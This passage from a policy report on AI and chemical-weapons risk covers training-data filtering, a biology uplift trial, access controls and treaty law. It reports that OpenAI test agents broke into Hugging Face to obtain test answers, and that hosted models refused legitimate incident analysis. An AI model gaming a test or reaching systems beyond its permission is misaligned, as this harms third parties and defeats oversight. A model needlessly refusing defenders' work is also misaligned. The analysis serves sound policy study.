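O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small part of the training text. That may describe knowledge about a particular virus, but it describes harmful chemistry less well, because the same general methods are used to make medicines, dyes and pesticides, and ordinary textbooks teach them. A developer could remove every document about chemical weapons and still produce a model capable of most of the chemistry involved. Removing that capability too would make the model much less useful to chemists.

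As Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a filter could do well on artificial examples but badly on real ones. The method that best identified harmful documents written by a language model did not help as a second check on real training text, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions.

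Filtering training data by the names of chemical weapons would remove history books, medical advice on treating exposure and documents about the treaty that bans the weapons. A model that knew nothing about dangerous substances might also give worse advice on preventing accidents.

Removing every explicit document may not be enough either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text, and cites research suggesting that they can infer facts that no single document states. Chemistry seems a likely place for this, because students learn general rules so that they can apply them to substances they have not studied.

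Researchers have proposed several ways to make filtering more precise or more durable:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes small pieces of text instead of whole documents. This could preserve a useful chemistry paper that contains one dangerous passage. The experiments used models with up to 1.8 billion weights.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to collect unwanted knowledge in one part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. In a test on Wikipedia articles, this removed biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did. The strict filter used for comparison had also removed the articles on chemistry and medicine.
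- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the text and also train the model against the unwanted subject during its original training. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore its medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

The second approach, building a model with a removable part, might be the most useful for a company that also sells hosted models. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. With a removable part, a developer could publish the reduced version for everyone and host the full version for approved chemists. But the study removed biology, and removing harmful chemistry without damaging ordinary chemistry would be harder.

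Glarou and Jaggi's result is impressive, but they used medicine as a stand-in and measured how well the model predicted medical text. It is unclear whether restoring practical chemical knowledge in a much larger model would take the same effort.

Developers of some specialised biological models have left data on viruses out of the training data, including the genomes of those that infect humans, animals and plants. Findings about filtering in language models may not apply to such models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) therefore reports experiments in which protein models of several sizes were trained with different levels of filtering, and measures how much computing it took to restore the lost ability. For drug-design models, the equivalent would be leaving out toxicity data. That would have the same drawback as a ban on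 toxicity prediction, and a misuser could add the data back, since much of it is public.

### How much language models help novices

Developers' thresholds are supposed to indicate when filtering, monitoring or withholding a model becomes necessary. In July 2025, shortly before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic now has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

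For a poisoner acting alone, CB-1 is probably the more relevant threshold because, as critics of the 2022 experiment noted, an attacker does not need a new compound. The molecules from that experiment are closer to the concern behind CB-2. It is hard to tell when a model crosses either threshold. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it "could not rule out" significant help for people with a basic scientific education. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it does not establish how much the model would help them.

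The best direct evidence comes from a trial in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted harmless tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus.

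Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes would have put the language-model group ahead.

People with language models showed some signs of benefiting. They did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without the models, and they finished about six days earlier. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

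The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have recognised the errors. People who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text cannot.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

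Nobody in the trial used gpt-oss, but participants had access to o3, and OpenAI's altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 in biology. A similar group of novices would therefore probably have gained little from gpt-oss. This conclusion does not extend to the strongest open models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the models in the trial. Users have also had more practice, and Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

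The trial's implications for chemistry are less clear. Novices would probably struggle to turn written advice into skilled work there too, and they would be just as likely to miss an error. But keeping cells alive and assembling genetic material are specific to biology, and some chemical tasks might be easier or harder. The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a poisoner would have to obtain. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial for chemistry.

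Researchers could run a chemistry trial using harmless compounds that require similar skills to prepare. It would have to be larger than the biology trial or use easier tasks. If 6.6% of people succeeded without a language model, the trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers would also have to publish the results quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session, and by most estimates open models catch up with closed ones in about that time.

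## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the costs of restricting access

Safeguards and access rules also stop people who have good reasons to use a model. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, while it was investigating an attack on its systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face first tried the leading American models, which refused much of the analysis. Its staff then did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released a month earlier. The case is about hacking, and only some of it applies to chemistry.

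### The attack and the refused analysis

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, based on Hugging Face's timeline. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the intruder had reached and which credentials it had taken.

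According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company's staff first sent the log to hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, though they say it would usually take days. Hugging Face later named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

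At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Afterwards OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives security teams fuller use of its models.

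### Disputed lessons

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. He has a point when the open model is about as good as the hosted one, because a refusal then delays an attacker only as long as it takes to switch. Applied generally, though, his rule would hold every developer to the standard of the least cautious. Uncensored models already answer questions about poisons, so by the same reasoning no hosted model should refuse them.

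Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a security team cannot risk having its tools refuse work or its account flagged during an attack. He also runs a business built on open models. His company's disclosure is more moderate. In it, the staff write that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and they advise security teams to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This advice needs much less evidence than Sacks's conclusion, and the incident supports it fairly well.

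The refusals affected the investigation, after the company had already detected the attack. The disclosure does not say how much time staff lost by switching models, so the incident does not show how much the refusals hindered the response. Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program for flaws. The reporters Soni and Singh asked both models' developers whether their safeguards hindered security work. OpenAI pointed to its trusted-access programme, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

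An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) concluded that a model's national origin is a poor guide to its value for security. That seems right, since an equally capable American model with published weights and few refusals would have worked as well. But GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse, and attackers value that too. Three weeks before the disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried the same model was making advanced hacking cheaper.

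### Privacy, cost and independence

Running GLM-5.2 in-house also meant that no attack records or stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. Privacy depends largely on where a model runs. In February 2025 South Korea's data protection authority temporarily pulled DeepSeek's app from the country's app stores because the company was sending users' data abroad without consent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The American company Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for requests to Fable so that it can detect misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A drug company might not want to send details of an unpublished molecule to another firm on those terms.

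Open models are often cheaper too. Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese open-weight models cost American companies 60–90% less than American alternatives, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by switching, even as its usage grew. But an organisation that runs a large model itself also has to buy or rent the computers, so it may save nothing if it uses the model only occasionally.

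Many institutions have little choice but to use open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to rely on proprietary ones. They can adapt an open model to their own language and laws. In countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, researchers cannot lawfully buy access to Claude. Small models matter most to poor universities, which may lack the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3.

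Open weights let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission. Lin and colleagues could prompt 84 uncensored models only because the weights were public, and OpenAI used its rivals' published weights to compare their models with gpt-oss. The provider of a hosted model can allow similar research, but it chooses the researchers and can withdraw access if it dislikes the results.

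### Benefits and refusals in chemistry

The best evidence that openness helps chemistry comes from specialised models. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used Chemprop, a program with public code, to search for antibiotics. They trained it on about 2,300 molecules, and it picked out halicin, a compound that others had studied as a diabetes drug. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in laboratory tests and cleared infections in mice. The team also used a toxicity model to help choose candidates, the same function that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed two years later. Halicin has not yet become an approved medicine, so this example shows only that the program made the search faster.

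AlphaFold 3 shows what researchers can lose when a developer hosts a chemistry tool but does not release it. Google DeepMind announced the model in May 2024. It predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, which is useful in drug design. At first DeepMind offered it only through a website that limited the number of daily predictions and did not let users enter new drug candidates. DeepMind had a commercial reason for these limits, because a sister company designs drugs. Scientists protested, and in November DeepMind published the code and offered the weights to academics on request. The restriction delayed outside drug researchers by about six months, but it did not keep the capability scarce for long, because other groups were by then releasing open models of the same type.

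There is less evidence about language models refusing legitimate chemistry questions. Anthropic put filters on Fable 5 for chemistry as well as for hacking and biology, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. These filters could fail in the way Hugging Face experienced. A toxicologist who asks how a nerve agent affects the body, or a safety officer who asks which stored chemicals react dangerously, has to name the hazard, and the name may trigger a filter. General tests suggest the problem is real. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, did not comply with some harmless requests in its developer's own test, though these were not specifically about chemistry.

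This would be fairly easy to measure. Chemists could submit several hundred questions from their ordinary work to hosted models, and a panel could count the refusals and judge how much each one mattered. A refused homework question matters little, since the student can use a textbook. A refusal during a poisoning or a chemical spill could be serious, although poison centres and emergency services have their own references and should not depend on a chatbot.

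### What a hosted provider can notice

The main argument for hosting is that the provider can see what people do and act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research with possible military uses. In the first, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was planned at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists disguised access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service.

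In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. But the platform's operator returned within days and later sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

Two of the cases involved toxins, which are closer to chemistry. One researcher built a collection of venom components and a system for designing new versions, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and had Claude keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filter let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The company banned these researchers for evading its regional restrictions, so someone doing the same work from a country it serves might have kept their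 account.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and because it withholds their names, outsiders cannot check how dangerous the work was. The company also has a commercial interest in showing the value of hosted models. Still, its account is more believable because it includes several failures. In one, a reseller gave access to more than a dozen customers, and one of them drafted a grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour.

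Monitoring also affects innocent users. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and 1,700 reversals. This reversal rate of about 3% doesn't measure how often bans were mistaken, because the company judged the appeals itself and some wrongly banned users presumably never appealed.

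Safeguards on hosted models can fail in chemistry too. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer. The July intrusion also casts doubt on how closely developers watch their own models. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of it only on 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Even so, OpenAI could then deactivate and encrypt the prototype.

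Some misuse combines the two kinds of model. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not disable the system.

Monitoring would probably work best against a poisoner with little training. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a harmful aim tend to be unsophisticated, and its safeguards are likely to catch them. Unlike most access controls, monitoring can also help warn the police. But someone who gets a refusal can still switch to an uncensored model.

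### The industry letter and Anthropic's response

On 24 July, as the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August there were 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

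The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny makes models safer. They ask the government to fund computing and shared datasets, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Many signatories would gain commercially, including Nvidia, whose chips run the models. The letter does not mention chemistry or biology.

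Dario Amodei replied a few days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses. He instead proposed tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

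The two sides agree that open weights are useful and that a general ban would be a mistake. They disagree mainly about when to act. The letter's signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm. That is reasonable for a hosted service, which the provider can change the next day, but evidence of harm from published weights would arrive after people had already downloaded them. Amodei wants models tested before release, but if the tests are mandatory, some models would presumably fail and their developers could not publish them. His proposal therefore allows bans on individual models, and which models are banned would depend heavily on who sets the pass mark.

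They also disagree about whether broad access favours defenders. Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers, because preparing a defence against an engineered virus could take years. Software supports the signatories' view better, since a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly and send the fix to everyone. Chemistry probably falls between the two. A chemical does not spread from person to person as a virus does, and some antidotes already exist. But detectors, protective equipment and trained hospital staff take time and money to provide, and a better model would help only a little in providing them.

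Mishcon de Reya questions Anthropic's position because Anthropic sells premium models to the US government. It also argues that the Hugging Face incident is evidence against keeping AI in closed systems. The incident shows that a closed developer can cause serious harm by accident. It is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse by the public, because no outside user took part in the attack.

Neither proposal would do much about specialised chemistry models. Amodei would exempt less capable models from the tests, including those from universities and start-ups, and this exemption would probably cover a small molecule generator.

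### Verified access, staged release and monitored hosting

Developers also have options between open publication and refusing everyone, such as relaxing safeguards for verified professionals. Anthropic had such a programme for security work at the time of the attack. It was free, covered Opus and Sonnet, and required an application, according to a July version of an Anthropic help page. Hugging Face might have met fewer refusals from Opus if it had joined beforehand, but it did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied.

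Joining would have required Hugging Face to let Anthropic retain its data. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping any of their data. Hugging Face would have had to either send out records that contained stolen credentials or accept the refusals.

The programme now has three levels of access. According to a later Anthropic page, organisations can apply for any level, but individual subscribers can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic also says that people who use Claude through another company's software can apply only if that company supports the programme, and that they cannot get the highest level.

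A chemistry programme would need to decide who counts as a professional. Employment at a drug company or a university is easy to check, but that test would exclude many students, school teachers, retired chemists and small firms. It might also admit the wrong people, since Anthropic describes the researchers in its biology cases as working scientists, and some had credible institutions behind them. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter cannot reliably detect a skilled user's intent. For such a programme to work, the provider would have to consider the project and the institution's record as well as the applicant's job title.

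Staged release means widening access step by step while watching for problems. Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to selected organisations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an extension of access to verified security teams. The provider can reverse any of these steps. A developer of open-weight models could host a model for several months, study how people use it and then publish the weights, but it could not undo publication. The developer must also keep the weights secret until then, which Meta did not manage with LLaMA. Early users gain an advantage over everyone else, as DeepMind's own drug researchers presumably did with AlphaFold 3.

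With monitored hosting, anyone may use the model, but the provider keeps records and looks for misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, and also argues for preserving a mix of open and closed models. In chemistry, a provider would need staff who could tell a dangerous series of questions from ordinary research, and would need to be clear about when to call the police.

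Several kinds of user would probably fare as follows.

| User | Verified access | Monitored hosting | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicologist at a large drug company | Admitted, if the company accepts data retention | Some refusals, and the provider keeps the questions | Can work privately |
| Doctor treating an unusual poisoning at night | Helpful only if the hospital registered earlier | Might meet a refusal | Helpful only if the hospital installed a model earlier |
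| University chemist in a country the provider does not serve | Excluded | Excluded | Available, if the university has the hardware |
| Scientist in a state weapons programme | May have convincing credentials | The provider might notice a pattern | Available and unobserved |
| Untrained person planning a poisoning | Excluded | Likely to meet refusals and perhaps a report to the police | Available and unobserved |

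Providers could solve the doctor's problem fairly easily by registering hospitals and poison centres in advance. Helping the chemist in a country that providers don't serve would be harder. A provider could accept applications from individual universities there, but it would have to check institutions it knows little about, and American export rules might forbid some access. For now, that chemist depends on open weights, and a rule that removed them would hurt the chemist more than the state programme, which could afford to train its own model.

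## The Chemical Weapons Convention and controls on materials

Chemical-weapons law covers toxic substances and the purposes for which people hold them, but mostly does not cover software. It is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. By 2023 the treaty had 193 member states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it, according to C&EN's *The OPCW’s never-ending fight to eliminate chemical weapons*.

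### The test of purpose

The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on living things. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that such a chemical, or a precursor used to make it, is a chemical weapon unless someone has it for a purpose the treaty allows. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Allowed purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

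Because people can lie about their purpose, the Convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the claimed purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, describes this requirement as a protection against abuse of the intent test. For example, a company that says it is studying a pesticide would have to explain why it holds far more of it than the study could use.

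This second condition, on quantity, has no good equivalent for software. A drug company and a poisoner might each have one copy of the same toxicity predictor, and nothing about the file would show that the poisoner had too much. A purpose test therefore works better for chemicals than for models.

The test also covers new substances that aren't on the treaty's lists. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal when attackers did so in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Member states later added agents of that family to the lists, and the change took effect in 2020.

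### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals for governments and inspectors to monitor routinely. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close precursors with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes on a large scale. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* describes the resulting system, in which states must ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors are used only for peaceful purposes.

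Companies report to their government, which sends annual declarations to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors normally visit a couple of hundred of the several thousand declared sites each year to check whether a plant's activities match its declaration. A member state can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

The convention's verification system is designed to detect government programmes and the diversion of industrial chemicals. It would rarely detect one person working in a shed, because declarations cover facilities and depend on quantity thresholds. Substances outside the schedules also get much less scrutiny, although the convention's ban on chemical weapons still applies to them.

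AI could help to find such gaps. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommend that its staff use synthesis-planning software to look for production methods that existing controls would miss. The findings would also help an attacker, so the organisation would have to share them with governments without publishing them.

### When using or publishing a model could be a crime

The treaty binds states, which must make the prohibited activities crimes for everyone on their territory and for their nationals abroad. Even very small countries have such laws. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* has separate offences for chemical weapons, Schedule 1 chemicals, and imports and exports. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* also applies to Indian citizens abroad and foreign branches of Indian companies. But a substantial minority of member states still lack complete legislation.

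These laws do not need to mention AI, because developing a chemical weapon is a serious crime in Britain and the United States whether the defendant used a chatbot or a textbook. It is harder to say how early the crime begins. Someone who asks a model an alarming question has probably not developed anything. To convict a person of an attempt, prosecutors generally have to prove a substantial step towards the crime in the United States, or an act that was "more than merely preparatory" in England. A person who plans with a model's help and then orders ingredients is much closer to meeting either standard.

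British terrorism law applies earlier, making it an offence to prepare for an act of terrorism or to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information useful to a terrorist. A saved answer from a model could be such information, whether the model ran online or on the user's own computer.

Some poisonings fall outside chemical-weapons law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the American statute implementing the Convention did not cover a woman's repeated attempts to poison her husband's lover, which it treated as a local crime. State laws against assault and murder still covered such acts, so the decision affects which prosecutor handles a case more than whether the act is illegal.

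The OPCW's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices for releasing them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. Software that proposes molecules fits none of these categories, so publishing a model's weights is not distributing a chemical weapon.

A publisher could still be liable for helping someone else. The Convention forbids assisting anyone in a prohibited activity, and most legal systems punish accomplices, usually if they knew about the crime or intended to help. The developer of a general-purpose model would rarely meet that condition, for the same reason that the 1999 American law on weapons instructions would rarely apply. Someone who adapts a model for a group that he knows is planning an attack would probably be guilty.

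An uploader who advertises that a model will help with chemical weapons, but knows nothing about who downloads it, is a more difficult case. English law can punish a person who does something believing that a crime will happen and that their act will assist it. The advertisement would be evidence of that belief, though the uploader could reply that it was a boast or a joke. No court seems to have decided such a case.

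### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW's advisers have followed the subject since 2012, when they noted the growth of chemical databases. In April 2024 the organisation met experts from IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and universities, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group on AI risks. That October it held a conference in Morocco with 190 participants. A working group of 15 people studied the subject throughout 2025, and the OPCW published their report in March 2026.

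The group writes that attackers have historically needed practical experience as well as access to precursors, equipment and suppliers. It thinks AI tools now make the planning easier by suggesting methods and conditions. This is plausible, but the supporting literature is largely about legitimate research and industry, where users already know how to work in a laboratory, so the time they save is not a good measure of what a novice could do.

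The OPCW report states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests that the organisation could instead contribute to certification standards and partner with AI developers, chemists and journals. Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. Others would help governments recognise misuse. None of the recommendations would give the OPCW power to order a developer or hub to withdraw a model.

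Member states responded politely but committed to little. In March 2026, Germany's deputy permanent representative welcomed the recommendations and the creation of a post for an AI adviser (Korczynski, 2026). The European Union (2026) also welcomed the report and asked for outside experts and civil society to take part in the work. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and wanted member states to discuss how to implement them. That discussion matters because the OPCW normally decides by consensus.

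By autumn, officials disagreed about how urgent the problem was. An American defence official told a London conference that AI, automated chemistry and other technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, as quoted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The published remark includes no evidence. Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero was more cautious. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* mentions that AI could change the threat but names Russia as the gravest danger to the Convention. Russia has its own chemists, so restricting public models would do little to reduce that danger.

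Britain also wants to update the inspection system for new technology, partly through the treaty's 2028 review, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The more immediate problem is a budget shortfall, which in November stood at a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

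The OPCW planned to pause operational activities in December, including training and other help for member states. The recommended programme to teach governments about AI misuse would fall into this category. Funding the OPCW's existing work might therefore do more for chemical security than adding new duties on AI, at least in the short term.

### Export licences and suspicious purchases

Several governments founded the Australia Group in 1985 after Iraq obtained materials for chemical weapons through ordinary trade. The members keep common lists of precursors, equipment and related technology, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. If one member refuses a licence, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Members also use "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has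 warned, that they may be for a weapon.

The catch-all rules are useful against new chemicals for the same reason as the Convention's test of purpose. But they depend on what the exporter knows, and a customer can hide behind an intermediary. The group is also informal, and China and Russia are not members, although they have their own export controls. Export licences do not affect domestic sales, so they have the same weakness against a domestic poisoner as export controls on weights.

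Domestic rules on purchases vary. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, and online marketplaces also have duties. Similar EU rules have applied since 2021 and require reports within 24 hours, but they cover explosives ingredients, not poisons as such. American suppliers must report unusual orders for chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but the United States does not seem to have an equivalent federal system for poisons in general.

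Checks on buyers work best when the seller knows what an ordinary order looks like. A farm supplier may notice a customer who cannot explain what a product is for, while a large website may process the order automatically. A written explanation is weaker evidence now that a language model can produce a convincing one. Sellers would do better to confirm that the company exists and that the buyer works there.

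Extending the rules to every chemical that could harm someone would be impractical, because many are household or industrial goods. The best compromise is probably to control a short list of the most dangerous substances and require sellers to report unusual orders for those on a longer list. This would somewhat inconvenience hobbyists and small businesses, but most drug designers would hardly notice, since they could still use any model they liked.

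### The lapse of the American chemical-facility programme

The United States has let its main security programme for chemical sites lapse. The Department of Homeland Security began the programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in 2007, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews the programme and what has happened since it lapsed.

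Of about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals in 2023, the programme classed some 3,200 as high-risk. These had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security, and had to check staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA was to inspect the facilities every two years.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the programme was still lapsed in November 2026.

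CISA can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, follow their security plans or accept inspections, according to its *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*. The agency offers ChemLock, a voluntary programme of security advice and training. But the number of active CISA staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, and the agency has reduced or ended most of its on-site assessments.

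Officials and companies told GAO that the most serious consequence of the programme's end was losing the watchlist checks, because companies cannot search the list themselves. When it ended, the programme was continuously checking about 500,000 people for roughly $500,000 a year. GAO recommended offering the checks on a voluntary basis. The department did not agree, and CISA officials cited the unknown number of participants and the privacy of personal data. Those are real difficulties, but the programme's past spending suggests that cost need not be the main obstacle.

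It is unclear how much the lapse has increased the danger. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects on security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. Many companies have presumably kept their fences and cameras. The programme mainly protected large stocks from attack, theft and insiders and was never a general control on purchases, so restoring it would do little to stop someone from buying a small amount elsewhere.

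Congress could renew this programme without deciding what counts as a dangerous model. It would apply to known buildings inside the country, where inspectors could check physical security, such as whether a gate was locked.

### Companies that make chemicals to order

Someone with a design but no laboratory might try to pay a contract company to make the substance. The closest comparison is made-to-order DNA, where members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed since 2009 to check customers and compare orders with databases of dangerous genes. The chemical industry does not seem to have a common screening system of that kind.

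Companies must obey the law on scheduled chemicals and exports, and many also check their customers. The industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme also covers safety and security. But Ekins and his colleagues complained in their 2022 commentary that there were few, if any, checks to stop a company from making a new and extremely toxic compound. A voluntary system also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since a customer they turn away can go to a less careful competitor.

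Chemical orders are harder to screen than DNA orders. A small change to a molecule can add or remove its toxicity, so comparing an order with a list of known agents will miss some dangerous compounds and flag many safe ones. A toxicity predictor could help staff decide which orders need an expert's attention, so banning such predictors would remove one of the better screening tools.

A legal duty to check customers and keep records would probably be the most useful improvement. It could resemble the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Small companies might need a shared service to do the screening for them. Drug companies would want assurances that the service would keep their unpublished structures secret.

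The OPCW's advisers are also interested in cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A RAND study they cite identified 15 organisations offering this service. The advisers warn that monitoring purchases would give only partial information, because a cloud laboratory's customer may never buy or handle the chemicals.

The laboratory, however, buys the materials and has a record of every instruction. The provider of a hosted model has a similar record, but the laboratory can also stop the physical work. This only helps if somebody reviews the orders. One review cited by the advisers describes the risks as manageable with clear human responsibility and good computer security.

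### What Aum Shinrikyo found difficult

Material controls are most valuable if making a weapon is harder than learning how to make one. The main historical evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that used a nerve agent to attack the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

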